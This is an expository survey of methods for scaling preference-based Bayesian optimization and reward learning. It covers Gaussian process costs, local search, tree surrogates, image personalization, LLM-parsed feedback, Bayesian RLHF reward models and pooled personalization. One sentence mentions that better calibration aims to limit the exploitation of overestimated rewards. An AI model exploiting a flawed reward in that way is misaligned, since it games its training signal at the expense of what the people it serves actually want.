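Computing a Gaussian process surrogate exactly requires inverting a matrix of kernel values, and the work grows with the cube of the number of observations. That is about a million operations for 100 observations, which a computer finishes almost at once, but about eight trillion for 20,000. Few people will answer more than a few hundred questions, so this computing time matters mainly when a simulator or another model supplies the answers.

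The space to search also grows with the number of parameters. A grid with ten values per axis has 100 points in two dimensions and 100 million in eight. Each trial gives information about nearby points, but in many dimensions hardly any points are near each other. Two random points are typically about 0.6 apart in a unit square and about 10 apart in a 600-dimensional unit cube. With a radial basis kernel and a length scale of 1, the correlation between two such points falls from 0.85 to practically zero. Even one extra penalty tripled the number of evaluations in the grid tests with coarse logs.

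Finally, each trial may require solving a whole task or taking up a person's time, and faster computers only help with the first. A method can reduce one of these three problems and leave the others unchanged, so a claim that it "scales" should specify which one it reduces.

### Assuming a smoother function

In 2024 Hvarfner and colleagues suggested addressing the distance problem simply by making the length scale grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. Two random points then have a correlation of about 0.92 in any number of dimensions. Doumont and colleagues report that this change made ordinary Bayesian optimization competitive on problems with about 6,000 parameters, sometimes with only 1,000 trials.

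They then tried the smoothest useful model, in which the function is a weighted sum of the parameters. In its plain form it did very badly, because its predictions and uncertainty both increase away from the centre, so the program tries only points on the boundary. They solved this by mapping the points onto a sphere, where every point is equally far from the centre. The new model matched or beat the best existing methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 parameters. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of observations, so with 100 parameters and 20,000 observations it takes about 200 million operations instead of eight trillion.

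These benchmark problems used numerical scores, not comparisons made by people. The programs also only had to find one good point, which is enough to tune a machine but wouldn't help a navigation program that has to rank unfamiliar routes. With 1,000 scores and 6,000 parameters, no program can work out how each parameter affects the result, even close to a single point.

### Searching near the current best

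*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) extended local search to learning from comparisons. Its most robust method, TuRPBO, looks for new options only inside a box around the best one so far. The box grows after several new options in a row win their comparisons and shrinks after several lose. Another method, GIPBO, makes d comparisons around the current point when there are d parameters, estimates the slope of the utility from the Gaussian process, and takes a step uphill. A third, PrefSQP, estimates the curvature as well as the slope, which helps set the step size.

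The table gives the average computing time in seconds for a whole run, with ten comparisons per parameter. Each column covers a different test function.

| Method | 6 parameters | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUBO over the whole space | 33 | 171 | 707 | 4,921 |
| TuRPBO | 46 | 143 | 520 | 3,162 |
| PrefSQP | 22 | 66 | 553 | 2,918 |
| GIPBO | 245 | 2,453 | 15,556 | not run |

GIPBO is slow because it refits the model for both possible answers to every question it considers. The main advantage of the other two methods is that they try better options along the way. On functions with many parameters and steep peaks, local search avoided most of the bad options that a global search tries. It helped less on very smooth functions, and it could get stuck on a low peak.

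All these tests simulated the judge with a known function plus noise. In the largest test, the program tuned 102 parameters of a simulated walking robot. It first tried 510 random settings, then made 1,020 comparisons starting from the best of them. TuRPBO found the best final controller. But if a person had to walk for ten seconds with each setting in a comparison, as in the prosthetic-leg study, 1,020 comparisons would take nearly six hours. Local search was also less reliable without the initial random trials, so it suits devices that come with reasonable default settings.

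Comparing each new option with the current best also connects the comparisons to one another. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive KappaSharp*, point out that EUBO proposes two new options every time. If someone has compared a with b and c with d, the answers give no direct evidence about whether a is better than c. Only the kernel links the two pairs, and it links them weakly if they are far apart. Shao and colleagues correct the surrogate for this instead of asking extra questions to link the pairs.

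### A surrogate made of simple rules

*DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree, which sorts options by questions such as "does the route have more than two left turns?" To choose each question, the program looks at the comparisons whose two options fall on different sides of the line. It scores the question by

|wins above the line − wins below the line| / number of comparisons.

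Suppose the commuter has compared ten pairs of routes, and the question being scored is whether a route has more than two left turns. The commuter chose the route with more than two left turns over one with two or fewer once, and did the opposite seven times. In the other two comparisons, the answer was the same for both routes. The score is then |1 − 7| / 10 = 0.6. The program picks the question with the highest score, groups the routes by their answers, and repeats the process within each group.

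It then estimates one utility for each final group, using the probit likelihood and Laplace's approximation. A tree usually needs only four to six levels of questions, which give at most 64 groups, so the calculation stays small however many comparisons she makes. The method ran 10 to 400 times faster than Gaussian processes. She can also read the tree and object if it misrepresents her.

The tests used eight known functions with two to six parameters and 200 error-free comparisons. The tree did better than Gaussian processes on three functions with many peaks, and worse on two smooth ones. Its disadvantage on smooth functions grew with the number of parameters, and the paper lists problems that have more than seven parameters as a weakness. This is probably because a tree gives every option in a group the same utility, so it needs many groups to follow a gentle slope in several directions.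 The method reduces the amount of computation but not the number of questions.

The paper also used real people's recorded rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Both the tree and the Gaussian process found a person's favourite in fewer than nine questions about 70 percent of the time. A knockout tournament finds the best of ten in nine questions, so the saving is modest.

### Choosing between images

Someone may remember the street she grew up on but be unable to describe it well enough for an image generator. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can help her. It shows her four variants of the best image she got from her prompts, she picks the one closest to her memory, and it makes four more. This repeats for 50 rounds.

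The generator represents an unfinished image as about 16,000 numbers, far too many to search with 50 answers. The program therefore searches over far fewer parameters, which warp the generator's internal features by shifting, scaling, rotating and bending them. The likelihood applies the softmax rule to the four images.

Each choice shows that the person preferred one image to three others, so 50 rounds give 150 comparisons. To choose the next four images, the program finds the warp with the highest expected improvement. It then places the candidates along the line between that warp and the current best, and adds random changes in the directions that seem to matter most.

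In this study a person made the choices, although the target was an existing picture so that the researchers could measure success. Thirty volunteers then judged which methods' final images were closest to the target. The study's method had a win rate of 71 percent. A version that replaced the person with an automatic measure of visual difference had a win rate of 32 percent, even though that measure had direct access to the target.

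The search ended closer to the target with four or six images per round than with two or ten. On the same measure, the final distance was 0.68 with two images, 0.55 with four and 0.54 with six. It rose to 0.64 with ten, probably because people choose less reliably when they have too many options. A search over 100 dimensions of the original 16,000 numbers reached only 0.67, so the choice of what to search mattered about as much as the extra images.

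The search stalled on some targets. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that the four images were sometimes equally good or bad, and that warps can't produce every change a person might want. The compressed space, like a small family of reward functions, may not contain what the person wants.

### Turning sentences into comparisons

A person can also give more information per answer by writing. If the commuter writes "I don't mind five extra minutes, but I hate having more than one left turn", she has ranked hundreds of pairs of routes at once. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract those rankings.

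In each round, the program tries several new settings and the person answers two questions about the results in her own words. The language model uses everything she has written so far to predict which result she would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. A Gaussian process learns from these comparisons, and an acquisition function picks the next settings. When the language model also chose the settings, the search often started well but then stopped improving.

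On ten test problems with five to eight parameters, one written message per round did at least as well as 8 to 16 comparisons. The advantage was largest in the first rounds and shrank as the other methods collected more answers.

These tests simulated the person with another language model, which had a written description of the true utility function. Someone who can describe her preferences that clearly needs less help than the artist or prosthesis wearer who knows what she likes only when she tries it. All 64 comparisons also come from the same few sentences. If the language model interpreting them misreads "I don't mind", many of the comparisons will be wrong in the same way. As with any consistent bias, the Gaussian process could then have low uncertainty about a wrong estimate.

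### Replacing the Gaussian process with a neural network

When developers train language models with reward models, they use a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is usually a neural network, which can score text or images without a designer choosing the features. But it usually needs many comparisons and gives no estimate of its uncertainty. Cercola and colleagues tried to add the careful choice of questions used in preferential Bayesian optimization to RLHF.

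The method applies Laplace's approximation only to the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn each text into about 512 features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Because only those weights are treated as uncertain, the matrix to invert has one row per feature, however many comparisons there are. To choose a question, the program draws one set of weights from the posterior and takes the best option under those weights. It then picks a rival, using a parameter α to set the balance between favouring strong rivals and favouring ones that are hard to predict.

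The first test used a known function shaped like a narrow curved valley, in 2, 5, 10 and 50 dimensions. In two dimensions, the new method's final error was 44 percent lower than that of preferential Bayesian optimization. In five dimensions, it matched the final error of preferential Bayesian optimization with 200 fewer comparisons. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, and Cercola and colleagues considered it infeasible in 50 dimensions.

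That last conclusion seems too strong. A table of kernel values for the 1,300 options in 650 comparisons takes about 14 megabytes, so the failure probably came from the implementation. Menn and colleagues ran a Gaussian process with EUBO on a 64-dimensional function for 640 comparisons in under 90 minutes.

The second test used a small language model with 70 million parameters. Another reward model, trained on a large set of preference data, acted as the judge. The table shows how often the new reward model agreed with held-out preferences, where guessing would score 50 percent.

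| Comparisons | Standard RLHF | Bayesian version, average over five values of α | Bayesian version, best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 60.8% | 63.5% |

The Bayesian version did better with 1,400 comparisons than the standard one with 3,500, which suggests it could need less than half as many. But the standard version got worse with more data, and the larger test was run only once, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The best α also changed from 0.5 to 1 between the two tests, and a developer would have to choose it without seeing the results. Cercola and colleagues left tests with human raters for later.

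Uncertainty in the last layer also can't reveal that the features themselves are wrong. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, allow the whole network to vary, but only in a few directions:

θ = Az + θ*.

Here θ* is the network's weights after a short initial training run, the columns of A are the main directions in which the weights moved during that run, and z is a short list of unknown numbers. A full covariance matrix for a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries, but if z has 100 numbers, its covariance matrix has only 10,000. The program updates the distribution over z after each answer and can sample as many networks from it as it needs to calculate information gain.

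On simulated robot-control tasks with known rewards, this method ran much faster than four other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty and needed about the same number of comparisons or fewer. But the directions stay fixed after the initial training, so the program can't represent uncertainty about anything outside them.

### Ten answers from a real person

Even the smaller language-model test used 1,400 comparisons, far more than one user would make. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) ask for only 5 to 20 because they set an easier goal. Their program, UserAlign, generates 20 texts or 40 images in response to a request and tries to find the one the user likes best. It models utility as a weighted sum of 64 or 512 features from an existing network, and it has to estimate the weights only well enough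 to choose from the pool.

It also treats every answer as correct, so each comparison rules out all the weights that disagree with it. This speeds up the search, but a wrong answer rules out the person's true weights. If people answered correctly 90 percent of the time, all ten answers would be right in only 35 percent of sessions. When no weights fit all the answers, the program uses the best-fitting ones.

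In a study with 960 people, some chose according to their own taste and others played a character described to them. The table shows how often participants preferred the final result to the generator's default.

| Task | UserAlign | Random questions | Random result from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, own taste, 10 answers | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Food advice, character, 10 answers | 89.2% | 78.3% | 44.2% |
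| Images, own taste, 20 answers | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |
| Images, character, 20 answers | 90.0% | 81.5% | 46.9% |

Most of the benefit came from asking any questions, however they were chosen. Choosing them well added 3 to 11 percentage points. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the small difference for images judged by personal taste could be due to chance. Sessions lasted about seven and a half minutes on average, including the final comparisons. UserAlign also starts over with every request, while a reward model can score new texts without asking more questions.

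### The case for pooling everyone's answers

Developers can avoid searching for each person's reward by training one large model on comparisons from many people, so a new user doesn't have to answer any questions. The dataset in Cercola and colleagues' language-model test has about 112,000 training comparisons. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) also consider it important for efficiency that training doesn't wait for each answer. By contrast, preferential Bayesian optimization usually can't choose its next question until the person has answered the last one.

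The drawback is that the average may suit nobody, as with a single reward fitted to drivers who disagree about left turns. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of formal and casual answers, which a pooled model scores about equally if users disagree. Pooling can also lead to a poor choice of questions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reduces the number of labels by asking about pairs with nearly equal rewards. If the scores are close only because people disagree, more answers from the same mixture of people won't separate them.

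Large reward models also often lack calibrated uncertainty, meaning their confidence doesn't match how often they are right. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes several attempts to improve calibration, including Laplace's approximation on a small set of added weights. These attempts aim to limit the exploitation of overestimated rewards.

Some methods combine pooled data with a few personal answers. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to match a new user to earlier ones. Suppose two earlier users start with equal weight, and the new user picks a screen that, according to the model, the first would pick with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. The first user's weight then rises from 50 to 67 percent. *PerSPL* (2026) starts from a small set of comparisons and uses the reward model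 to label further pairs on the user's behalf. This reduces the number of questions but could reinforce an early mistake.

Such a model may have learned little about the individual. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested this by giving each user the parameters or examples fitted to someone else. For every trained method, the swap changed the selected outputs' word overlap with a reference text by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the personal comparisons had made almost no difference. Any study of personalisation could run the same check, for example by planning the commuter's routes with her neighbour's reward and asking whether she notices.
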